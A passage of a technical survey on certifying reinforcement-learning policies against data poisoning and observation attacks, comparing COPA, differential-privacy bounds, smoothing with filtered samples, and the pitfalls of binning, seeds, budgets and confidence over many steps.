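The search also treats each state separately, so it lets the adversary corrupt one set of policies at one step and a different set at the next. In reality, the corruption is fixed before the episode begins. The bound is still valid, but it may be lower than the true worst case.

COPA's tree, like LoRE's, requires discrete actions, a fixed starting state and a deterministic environment, because it needs finitely many actions at each state and one known next state for each action. The vote also requires discrete actions, because 50 policies that each output a motor command would probably produce 50 different numbers, leaving no majority to certify. For random environments, Wu and colleagues suggest sampling each transition repeatedly to find its likely outcomes, which would make the bound statistical and the tree larger. The vote certificate for a single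 decision already covers random environments, since it does not involve the next state.

Even in deterministic games, the tree could grow too fast to search complete episodes. Wu and colleagues certified all 30 steps of Highway, but only 400 steps of Freeway and 75 of Breakout, two Atari games whose usual lengths Liu and colleagues give as 2,000 and 600 steps. In these shortened episodes, the vote scored only 4 points in Freeway and 2 in Breakout even without corruption, so there was little return to certify.

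### Differential privacy as a certificate

Differential privacy limits how much a computation's output can reveal about any one record in its data. The training procedure must be random, and its distribution of possible results must stay nearly the same if a few records change. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) recognized in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* that this property also limits what an adversary can achieve by changing records. Liu and colleagues apply this idea to offline reinforcement learning.

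Let $\pi$ be a policy trained on the clean dataset and $\tilde\pi$ one trained on a corrupted version. The training procedure is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-private for a corruption budget if, for any two datasets within that budget of each other and any set $S$ of policies,

$$\mathbb{P}[\pi \in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\mathbb{P}[\tilde\pi \in S] + \delta.$$

Smaller values of $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ give a stronger guarantee. Here both describe the whole budget, not a single record.

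To turn this into a bound on return, let $C(\pi)$ be the expected return of a particular policy, averaged over the randomness of the environment. Suppose it always lies between 0 and $b$. Let $J$ be the average of $C(\pi)$ over the randomness of training, and let $\tilde J$ be the same average after corruption. The policies with $C(\pi) > t$ form a set, so the guarantee applies to them for every $t$. The average of a non-negative quantity is the integral of its probability of exceeding $t$, which gives

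$$J = \int_0^b \mathbb{P}[C(\pi) > t]\,dt \;\le\; \int_0^b \left(e^{\epsilon}\,\mathbb{P}[C(\tilde\pi) > t] + \delta\right)dt \;=\; e^{\epsilon}\tilde J + b\delta.$$

Rearranging,

$$\tilde J \ge e^{-\epsilon}(J - b\delta).$$

Suppose policies for the 20-step cart have an average return of $J = 16$ out of a possible $b = 20$, with $\epsilon = \ln 2$ and $\delta = 0.001$. The guaranteed return is $(16 - 0.02)/2 = 7.99$.

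The derivation doesn't use actions or transitions directly. Continuous motor commands, random wind and random starting states enter only through $C(\pi)$, so the bound holds for any combination of them. The bound requires only a bounded return and private training.

The same guarantee can give a better number. Applying it to the shortfall $b - C(\pi)$, with the two datasets swapped, gives

$$\tilde J \ge b - e^{\epsilon}(b - J) - b\delta.$$

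In the example, the average shortfall is 4. Corruption can at most double it and add 0.02, so the return is at least 11.98, compared with 7.99 under the first bound. Ma and colleagues prove this form for quantities that are never positive, such as the return minus $b$. Ignoring the small effect of $\delta$, this bound beats the first when $J/b$ exceeds $e^\epsilon/(e^\epsilon+1)$, which is two thirds in the example. Unlike the first bound, it depends heavily on $b$, so setting the maximum return higher than necessary weakens it.

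### Stating the budget

Many tools for private training report $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ for one changed record, and using those values for a larger attack would overstate the guarantee. If $\epsilon_1$ and $\delta_1$ apply to one record, Ma and colleagues show that for $k$ records one may use

$$\epsilon = k\epsilon_1, \qquad \delta = \delta_1\,\frac{e^{k\epsilon_1}-1}{e^{\epsilon_1}-1}.$$

If $\epsilon_1 = \ln 2$ and $\delta_1 = 0.001$ in the cart example, the first bound falls from 7.99 for one record to 1.98 for three and is vacuous for ten. To keep the total $\epsilon$ at $\ln 2$ for 70 records, $\epsilon_1$ must be about 0.01.

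Liu and colleagues get their best results with Rényi differential privacy, which limits the Rényi divergence between the two distributions of policies. For a divergence of order $\alpha$, their bound is equivalent to

$$\tilde J \ge e^{-\epsilon} J \left(\frac{J}{b}\right)^{1/(\alpha-1)}.$$

With $\alpha = 10$ and the other values unchanged, it gives 7.8 for the cart. This is slightly lower than before, but Rényi privacy bounds the privacy lost over many training updates more tightly, so a given amount of noise can support a larger budget. In one Freeway test, the average certified size for single decisions was 58.7 trajectories with Rényi privacy and 0.7 with ordinary differential privacy.

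### Training with clipped and noisy updates

Private training clips each record's effect on an update to a maximum size $C$, then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to the total. For the transition budget, a record is a single transition, and the algorithm clips its gradient. For the trajectory budget, the algorithm trains a copy of the current network on each sampled trajectory and clips the resulting change to the network. Clipping limits how much a corrupted record can change the policy, and the noise masks much of that change.

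Liu and colleagues tested this on Freeway, Breakout and the simulated robot HalfCheetah, which has continuous actions. Each dataset had 2 million transitions, split into 976, 3,648 and 2,000 trajectories respectively. They trained 50 policies for each setting and ran each policy ten times to estimate $J$.

More noise increased the certified sizes but lowered the return on clean data. In HalfCheetah, the return fell from 96.5 with ordinary training to 90.5, 87.0 and 83.4 at noise levels $\sigma$ of 1, 2 and 3. The table shows the other two environments, with policies trained by deep Q-learning. Its last column is the average number of changed trajectories that a single decision could withstand.

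| Environment | Training | Clean return | Certified trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | No defence | 20.1 | – |
| Freeway | COPA, 50 parts | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| Freeway | Private, $\sigma = 2$ | 16.6 | 58.7 |
| Freeway | Private, $\sigma = 3$ | 16.0 | 102.4 |
| Breakout | No defence | 385.4 | – |
| Breakout | COPA, 50 parts | 325.7 | 6.6 |
| Breakout | Private, $\sigma = 1.5$ | 320.8 | 7.6 |
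| Breakout | Private, $\sigma = 2$ | 268.4 | 16.9 |

At similar clean returns, private training does much better in Freeway but only slightly better in Breakout. Noise also lowers the return to which the bounds apply. In Freeway, a guarantee of half the 16.0 return is 8.0, which is 60% below the undefended policy's 20.1.

Liu and colleagues also attacked HalfCheetah policies trained with $\sigma = 2$. Reversing the sign of every reward in 10% of the trajectories reduced the average return to 68.5, well above the certified lower bound of 48.8. With 20% of the trajectories changed, the return was 61.0 and the bound was 23.2. Ma and colleagues found a similar gap for simpler learners. The bound does not use the shortfall, which could explain part of the gap.

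### 7.17% against 0.008%

Liu and colleagues report that an adversary can corrupt up to 7.17% of Freeway trajectories while their method keeps the certified loss of return below half. They report 0.008% for COPA, a ratio of about 900.

Most of this ratio comes from the difference in dataset size. COPA's original Freeway dataset had 121,892 trajectories, so 0.008% is about ten. The Freeway dataset of Liu and colleagues had 976, so 7.17% is 70. The 0.008% cannot refer to the smaller dataset, where it would be less than a tenth of a trajectory. By count, the advantage is about seven to one, or 14 to one for replacements, because COPA counts each replacement twice. In Breakout, Liu and colleagues' 2.05% is about 75 trajectories, and COPA's 0.0075% is about 16.

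The two methods also certify different quantities, so even the counts are not directly comparable.

| | COPA | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Return | One episode from a fixed start | Average over training runs, starts and random events |
| Episode in the tests | 400 steps of Freeway, 75 of Breakout | Full length |
| Environment for the return bound | Deterministic | Either |
| Actions for the return bound | Discrete | Either |
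| Certainty | Sound | Statistical |

In practice, the average over training runs can differ from what a deployed policy earns. In the cart example, 80% of training runs might produce a policy that always earns 20, and the rest a policy that earns nothing. The average is 16, but any single policy earns either 20 or 0. Training 50 policies and deploying the best one is a different procedure, which would need its own privacy analysis. The method's certificate for single decisions applies to a different policy, the majority vote over training runs.

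Liu and colleagues treat their 500 episodes as independent, which gives a margin of error of 8.7% of the range of returns at 99.9% confidence. But the episodes come from 50 trained policies, ten from each. If the results vary mainly between training runs, the sample is closer to 50 independent values, for which the margin is 27.6%.

It is also unclear whether the trajectory results used enough noise for a useful certificate. Liu and colleagues chose the sampling rate to give a batch size of 32, but they do not report the number of updates or the values of $\epsilon$. If each update draws 32 of the 976 Freeway trajectories, 70 corrupted ones supply an average of 2.3 per update. Over 100 updates, they can push the network by a total of $230C$ in one direction, while the noise adds up to only about $10C$ to $30C$, which is far too little. The trajectory results are plausible only if each update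 draws far fewer trajectories and the training is short, so the code is worth checking before relying on them. The transition results do not have this problem, because 145 corrupted transitions among 2 million would appear in only about one update in 430.

### When the data may already be corrupted

Both methods start from a clean dataset and certify against possible corruption of it. In practice, the defender often has only the received dataset, which may already be corrupted. The certificates still help because the distance between the two datasets is the same in either direction. If COPA's vote on the received data has a margin of 11, and the adversary made at most 11 changes, a policy trained on the clean data would have taken the same action.

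The defender can measure the trained policy's return by testing it, without a certificate. The privacy guarantee then limits how much the corruption could have lowered the average return. If policies trained on the received data earn an average of 8, with $\epsilon = \ln 2$, $\delta = 0.001$ and $b = 20$, policies trained on clean data could not have averaged more than $2 \times 8 + 0.02 = 16.02$.

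A direct test can miss a backdoor, which is corruption that makes the policy misbehave only when a particular trigger appears, such as a coloured patch in the image. COPA's margin also covers observations that contain the trigger, but it must be computed for those observations. Researchers are also developing certificates against backdoors outside reinforcement learning, for example in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026).

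### What a continuous action would need

Liu and colleagues' return bound covers both discrete and continuous actions. They describe their certificates as covering both, but they define the certificate for single decisions only for a discrete list of actions. This second certificate holds if the winning action's share of the votes stays above every other action's share after corruption. For HalfCheetah, they report only the return bound.

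As with false readings, a certificate for a continuous action needs a permitted range instead of "the same action". It also has to replace the vote with a summary that a few corrupted policies cannot move far. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, do this for models that predict a number. They train an odd number $T$ of models on separate parts of the data and take the median prediction. If $m$ of the models predict at most $y$, the median stays at or below $y$ for up to

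$$R = m - \lceil T/2 \rceil$$

changed models. Suppose 51 policies control the cart's motor, 40 of them command at most 0.2, and 45 command at least −0.1. The upper limit then survives 14 changes and the lower limit 19, so the median stays between −0.1 and 0.2 for any 14 trajectories added or removed. Like COPA's vote, this certificate is sound and requires reproducible training. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested it on regression and classification, not on policies.

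Hammoudeh and Lowd also point out that COPA's type of argument assumes one changed record can alter any model's output arbitrarily. If some models can be shown to withstand several changes, the adversary has to change more records to alter their outputs, and the certified number of changes rises.

Private training could support a similar claim. For any threshold $y$, the privacy guarantee limits how much corruption can change the share of trained policies that command at most $y$. With $\epsilon = \ln 2$ and $\delta = 0.001$, a share below 24.95% stays below 50% after corruption. The median command over training runs therefore stays between roughly the 25th and 75th percentiles of the commands from clean training. With 50 trained policies and 95% confidence, the range would run from the seventh-lowest command to the seventh-highest. Like the earlier percentile bounds for false readings, this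 range bounds the change in action, but it applies to the median policy, not to any single trained policy.

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) instead computes an interval for each network parameter that is guaranteed to contain every value that training on corrupted data could produce. For a policy, bound propagation could then use these intervals to enclose every action the policy might take at a given state. This would certify a single trained policy without a vote or a median, provided that the intervals stayed narrow enough during training.

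## Moving a certificate to another setting and checking it

A certificate that holds for every perturbation in a set also holds for any subset of it. A certificate therefore carries over to a new adversary if everything that adversary can do lies within the old set. The same rule covers starting states, ranges of unknown parameters and, for safety claims, the horizon. If a proof shows that the cart is safe for 20 steps from any start within 0.5 metres of the centre, the cart is also safe for 10 steps from any start within 0.2 metres.

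Bounds on averages are an exception, because a bound on an average over starts, gusts or training runs holds only for the distribution in the certificate. Suppose the cart earns 20 from nine out of ten equally likely starting positions and 0 from the tenth. Its expected return is 18, so a certified lower bound of 18 is correct for that distribution but false if the cart always starts from the tenth position.

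### Pixels, switches and categories

A bound over all real pixel values also covers 8-bit images, but checking a policy on all 256 brightness levels of a pixel does not cover a brightness of 100.5, where the network may act differently. Shrinking an image can produce such values because it usually averages neighbouring pixels. Kumar and colleagues, for example, use 84 × 84 grey images in place of the 210 × 160 colour frames that Atari games produce. Averaging two pixels at levels 100 and 101 gives 100.5, unless the software rounds the result.

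Rounding makes the reverse conversion possible. If the software rounds every input before passing it to the network, the rounding becomes part of the policy, and a check of the 256 levels covers every real value between them. Lee and colleagues state their certificates for such a grid, with a budget on the number of changed entries. With rounding, these certificates also cover real-valued changes, because altering $r$ entries before rounding alters at most $r$ afterwards. A budget on the size of the change must account for rounding, because brightening a pixel by a tenth of a level can push it past a rounding threshold and change it by a whole level.

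*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* shows what can go wrong when perturbations do not match the observations. Four robots cross an 8 × 8 grid, and each observes a 5 × 5 window with three layers showing obstacles, other robots and the direction of its goal. All 75 entries are 0 or 1, but the attacks change them by fractions such as 0.2. Rounding each entry would remove any change smaller than 0.5, while a real fault, such as a false obstacle, changes an entry by 1. With the study's noise level of 0.1 and 500 samples, no certified radius can exceed about 0.22, so none of its certificates covers even one false obstacle.

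For categorical observations, a Euclidean radius must be converted into a number of category changes. Software often codes a category as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the position for that category and 0 elsewhere. Wood, ice and carpet become (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). Changing one category changes two entries, so changing $k$ categories moves the observation a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt{2k}$. Three changes move it 2.45 and four move it 2.83, so a certified radius of 2.5 covers up to three changes.

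Gaussian smoothing can rarely provide such a radius. LoAct, CROP's method for single decisions, cannot certify more than about $2.25\sigma$ with its usual 10,000 samples, so a radius of 2.5 requires $\sigma$ of at least 1.1. The noise on each entry would then be larger than the difference between 0 and 1. A certificate that counts changes is usually a better starting point. Bojchevski and colleagues count added and deleted 1s separately. Changing a category adds one 1 and deletes another, so a certificate for three additions combined with three deletions covers three changed categories.

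If the network instead replaces categories with learned vectors, the distances depend on its embedding table. When the two most distant vectors are $D$ apart, changing $k$ categories moves the input by at most $D\sqrt{k}$. With $D = 3$, a single change can move the input by up to 3, so a radius of 2.5 might not cover it.

### Dividing continuous actions into bins

Several methods need a finite list of actions, which can be made by dividing each motor's range into bins. With 20 bins per joint, a robot arm with six joints has $20^6$, or 64 million, possible combinations of bins. A network can avoid listing them all by choosing a bin for each joint separately, which needs only 120 outputs. The tree search for a whole episode still has to branch on the combinations. Even if false readings leave only two possible bins per joint, there are 64 combinations at each step and about $10^{18}$ sequences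 over ten steps.

Binning also makes decisions unstable near bin edges. Suppose the cart's commands, from −0.5 to 0.5, fall into 20 bins of width 0.05, and the policy commands $-0.5\,o$ when the reading is $o$ metres. The command crosses a bin edge each time the reading changes by 0.1 metres, so every reading is within 0.05 metres of a point where the bin changes. An adversary who can shift the reading by 0.1 metres can therefore change the bin at any reading, although the command changes by only 0.05.

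Narrower bins make this worse, but wider ones make control less precise. Having more joints also makes it worse. If each of six joints has a stable bin in 80% of states, independently of the others, all six are stable in only 26%.

The better claim for a binned action is that it moves by at most a certain number of bins. This is the bounded change from the section on continuous actions, with a small allowance for rounding. Binning therefore helps methods that can follow a few neighbouring actions, but it does not make a continuous policy's actions stable.

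### Fixing the random seed

A seed determines the random numbers that a simulator uses to generate random events. Fixing the seed makes the tree search possible, as in the Atari searches by Wu and colleagues, but the result covers only that seed.

Repeating the search on many seeds gives a statistical certificate for the random environment. Suppose we draw 300 seeds independently and prove for each one that the return stays at or above 15 under every permitted attack. If more than 1% of seeds failed this test, the chance that all 300 passed would be below $0.99^{300} = 4.9\%$. So we can say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of seeds fail. If returns are never negative, the expected return under attack is then at least $0.99 \times 15 = 14.85$.

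The guarantee holds even against an adversary who can foresee every gust, because each search lets the adversary plan with knowledge of the seed. An adversary who knows less cannot do more damage.

One failure among the 300 would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 seeds without a failure. We must choose the number of seeds in advance and cannot replace any that fail. We also cannot reuse seeds from training, since the policy may have adapted to them. If each proof is based on samples, its chance of error adds to the 5%.

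Time is the main obstacle. Each search takes a few hours to five days, so 300 searches would take between about a month and four years on one machine. The method also requires a simulator that reproduces the real distribution of events, because it needs to fix the random seed, which is impossible with real events such as gusts of wind.

### Policies with memory and teams of robots

Many policies remember earlier observations. A recurrent network, for example, carries a hidden state from step to step, and its action depends on that state and the current observation. A certificate for one hidden state does not cover the others. Marzari and colleagues point out that most verification methods treat the policy as memoryless or follow it over a fixed number of steps. Neither approach covers all the hidden states that longer histories could produce. An interval containing all of them would give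 a sound certificate, but it usually also includes hidden states that no history can produce, and these can make a safe policy fail the check.

In a team of robots, the joint action is stable if each robot's action is stable, but actions that are safe individually can be unsafe together. For example, two robots may each be right that a cell is empty and safe to enter, but they collide if both enter it. One open question that Marzari and colleagues list is when checking each robot separately is enough to guarantee the team's safety.

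### Discarding noisy samples

Discarding some noisy copies before counting votes can invalidate the radius given by the usual formula, as explained for continuous actions. Khilji and colleagues show how to correct the calculation, including for software that discards copies on which the network is unsure.

Let $s_a$ be the share of all noisy copies that pass the filter and vote for action $a$, and let $\zeta$ be the share of all noisy copies that pass the filter. Among the copies that pass, the vote share for $a$ is $s_a/\zeta$, but the Gaussian comparison applies only to $s_a$.

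In the simplest example, the observation is a single number and $\sigma = 1$. The software keeps a copy only if the network is more than 90% confident. The network is that confident below −1, where it chooses one action, and above 1, where it chooses the other. By symmetry, the decision changes at 0.

At an observation of −0.1, 18.4% of the copies fall below −1, 13.6% fall above 1, and the software discards the remaining 68%. Of the copies it keeps, 57.6% vote for the leading action, which gives a radius of 0.191 under the usual formula. But the decision changes at a shift of only 0.1.

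The repair is to count the discarded copies in the total. If $L_1$ is a lower confidence limit on $s_a$ for the leading action and $U_2$ is an upper limit for every rival, the radius is

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(L_1) - \Phi^{-1}(U_2)\right).$$

With the exact shares of 18.4% and 13.6%, this gives $\frac{1}{2}(-0.9+1.1) = 0.1$, the true distance. The policy stays the same, because dividing every share by $\zeta$ does not change their order. The repair needs no extra runs of the network, but it does require a fixed number of noisy copies. If the software keeps drawing until it has 100 survivors, the total number of copies is random, and the confidence limits must allow for that.

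The correction can be large. Suppose that out of 10,000 copies, 8,000 are discarded, 1,800 vote for one action and 200 vote for another. The surviving shares of 90% and 10% would give a radius of $1.28\sigma$, but the valid radius is $0.57\sigma$, before any allowance for sampling error. Khilji and colleagues also prove that no correction based only on the surviving shares can work, because for any share between 50% and 100%, some filter produces that share at an observation arbitrarily close to one where the decision changes.

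The usual formula is safe if the filter keeps a fixed convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two points of the set stays inside it. For example, the cart's software can discard noisy positions off the track, because the remaining positions form a single interval. It can also keep each of several readings within fixed limits, which gives a box. But a confidence filter can leave separate pieces, as in the example, and removing the area around an obstacle leaves a hole. The set must also be the same before and after the attack, so a filter that keeps only noisy copies near the received reading needs its own analysis.

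Khilji and colleagues tested the error on an image classifier, using the released code for AuditVotes, a defence that discards low-confidence votes. The table shows the share of 10,000 photographs that each calculation certified as correctly classified at a radius of 0.5.

| Calculation | Photographs |
|---|---|
| Surviving votes in the usual formula (invalid) | 60.07% |
| All copies in the total | 32.02% |
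| No filter | 39.17% |

With a valid calculation, the filter weakened the certificate, though it had appeared to strengthen it. Khilji and colleagues also found a certificate that works for some filters with separate pieces, based on a limit on how widely the surviving copies spread. For one such filter, it certified 892 of 2,000 photographs at a radius of 0.2, compared with 725 when counting all copies. Smoothing without a filter certified 948.

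They also certify whole episodes of a simulated navigation task against an adversary who shifts the centre of the noise by a total of up to 0.02. This does not yet cover false observations, because the software computes the centre of the noise from the observations. If any change in the observations moved the centre by at most twice the size of that change, the certificate would cover a total observation error of up to 0.01.

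### Which policy the certificate covers

The path-finding study deploys the unsmoothed network, which its certificates do not cover. The table compares four of its training methods. The penalty encourages a large certified radius. A "student" is a network trained on another network's recorded episodes.

| Training | Success without attack | Success under the worst attack tested | Mean certified radius, smoothed version |
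|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 95.8% | 2.5% | 0.088 |
| Adversarial training | 96.7% | 59.2% | 0.139 |
| Adversarial training, then the penalty during further play | 95.0% | 77.5% | 0.141 |
| Adversarial training, then a student trained with the penalty | 57.5% | 0.8% | 0.207 |

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* reports that the network with the largest certified radius performed worst when deployed. It attributes this to the student reaching situations that were not in the recorded episodes.

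The radii don't cover the attacks in the table either. A change of 0.2 in all 75 entries has a Euclidean length of 1.73, about eight times the largest radius the study could have certified.

A certificate also applies only to one set of weights. In the study, three runs of the further play from the same starting network led to success rates of 72.5%, 75.8% and 84.2% under the worst attack. Retraining the policy or compressing its weights to fit a smaller processor requires a new certificate unless the proof covers the change. For smoothing, the deployed policy must also use the same noise, clipping and rule for combining noisy copies as the certified policy.

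### The budget and the range of returns

The budgets in the certificate and the threat must cover the same period and the same group of inputs. In the path-finding task, an adversary may alter the observations of four robots at each of 64 steps, or 256 observations in all. If it changes each observation by 0.141, the combined change has a Euclidean length of $0.141 \times \sqrt{256} = 2.26$. A certificate for the whole episode would need a budget of 2.26 to cover that adversary.

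Bounds on an expected return also require a true limit on losses. Suppose the cart earns 20 in 99% of episodes, but in the other 1% it destroys equipment and earns −1,000. Its expected return is 9.8. A set of 100 test episodes has a 37% chance of containing no such accident, and someone who then took the range of returns from those tests would badly overstate the guarantee. Wu and colleagues avoid this by taking the range from each game's specification.

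An upper limit on returns is easier to impose than a lower one. Counting every return above 20 as 20 can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the reduced average also holds for the true one. Counting every return below 0 as 0 is not valid, because it can raise the average. If no lower limit exists, one can certify a percentile or the probability of a return above some threshold, neither of which requires a bounded range. Bounded rewards do not guarantee a bounded return. A reward of at most 1 per step bounds the return over 200 steps or with discounting, but not in an undiscounted episode that can run forever.

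### The model

Marzari and colleagues note that most verification methods assume known or accurately approximated dynamics, while real systems also face model errors, disturbances and gradual change. For worst-case proofs, an error in the model can be treated as an extra disturbance. The cart that steers towards the centre, with reading errors of up to 0.3 metres, stays within 0.3 metres of it. If the model may also misplace the next position by 0.05 metres, the bound becomes

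$$|x_{t+1}| \le 0.5\,|x_t| + 0.15 + 0.05,$$

and the cart stays within 0.4 metres. The other cart, which cancels a reported wind, has no force that brings it back. The same model error lets the adversary drive it off the track at step 11 instead of step 14.

For random dynamics, one can measure the model's error by the total variation distance between its next-state distribution and the true one. If this distance is at most $\tau$ in every state, the probability of failure over $H$ steps differs from the model's by at most $H\tau$. With $\tau = 0.0001$ and 1,000 steps, this bound is ten percentage points, so a verified failure probability of one in a million guarantees only that the true probability is below about 10%.

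Smoothing a whole episode does not require a written model of the environment, but the test episodes must come from the environment where the policy will run, because a certificate based on simulator episodes holds only in that simulator.

### Confidence over many steps

The chances of error add up over an episode, as with the 20 decisions in the first section. If each of 1,000 certificates has a 0.1% chance of being false, the sum of these chances, called the union bound, is 100%, which gives no useful joint guarantee. Even if the errors are independent, the probability that all 1,000 hold is only about 37%.

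The path-finding study certifies 1,500 states, each with a 0.1% chance of error. That is acceptable for comparing average radii, as the study does, but not for claiming that every certificate is correct. For 95% confidence in all 1,500 together, each may have an error chance of at most 0.0033%, which lowers the largest possible radius only slightly, from about 0.22 to 0.20. Even then, the claim covers only those 1,500 states, and a new episode may visit others. Smoothing a whole episode avoids both problems.

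### What attacks can test

Attacks can show how tight a bound on the minimum return is. If the certificate guarantees a return of 12 and an attack lowers the actual return to 13, the worst case is between 12 and 13, and a better proof could raise the guarantee by at most 1. If the attack only lowers the return to 19, either the bound is loose or the attack is weak, so the result does not prove that the policy is robust.

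More computation does not always make an attack stronger. In the path-finding study, the ordinary PPO policy had a success rate of 2.5% under a single gradient step with a budget of 0.2, but 72.5% under a ten-step search with the same budget, even taking the worst of five random starts. Both attacks are designed to change each robot's action, not to make the team fail, which may explain why the longer search did less harm. Testing with only the longer search would have made the policy look fairly robust.

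An attack that does more damage than a certificate allows reveals a mistake. The proof may be wrong, or the attack and the certificate may use a different policy, norm, scaling or budget. Khilji and colleagues tested the filtered classifier this way. They chose 128 photographs without running the model, searched for label changes within the invalid radii, and confirmed 12, at distances between 86% and 99% of the claimed radius.

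Random variation can make a correct certificate look false. Suppose a certificate guarantees success in at least 74% of episodes, and a policy under attack succeeds in 70 out of 100. The true success rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 79%, so this result doesn't contradict the certificate. The same 70% rate over 10,000 episodes would contradict it.

Another test is to run the certification code on a policy with a known answer. The steering cart's command is linear, so its exact response to any reading error is easy to calculate. If the code reports a smaller response, it has a bug.

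Enumeration methods go further than attacks by mapping the regions of observations that lead to unsafe actions. Marzari and colleagues report that, for an aircraft collision-avoidance network, the exact method took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate method found 90.5% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds. The approximate map can guide retraining, but an observation outside it may still be unsafe because the map misses 9.5% of the unsafe region.

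### Assumptions and the settings they fit

The table shows where the main assumptions hold, what can replace them, and where a certificate that relies on them fails.

| Assumption | Where it holds | What can replace it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite actions | Games, grid worlds, choices from a fixed list | A bound on the change of action; smoothing or private training for the return | Exact action stability or a complete tree search for motor commands |
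| Known dynamics | Written models and simulators with known equations | A proved limit on model error, ranges of transition probabilities, or test episodes from the real environment | Environments that drift beyond the error limit or no longer resemble the test episodes |
| Determinism | Simulators with a fixed seed and start | Many independent seeds, an average over random events, or a supermartingale | A bound for one seed applied to new episodes |
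| Bounded return | Limited rewards with a fixed horizon or discounting | An imposed upper limit if losses are bounded; otherwise a percentile or a success probability | Expected returns when losses have no limit |
| Additive noise | Positions, speeds and pixel values | Random flips, masking or deletion for switches, categories and words | Arbitrary numeric codes for categories; noisy copies that pass a filter with gaps, unless the total includes the discarded copies |
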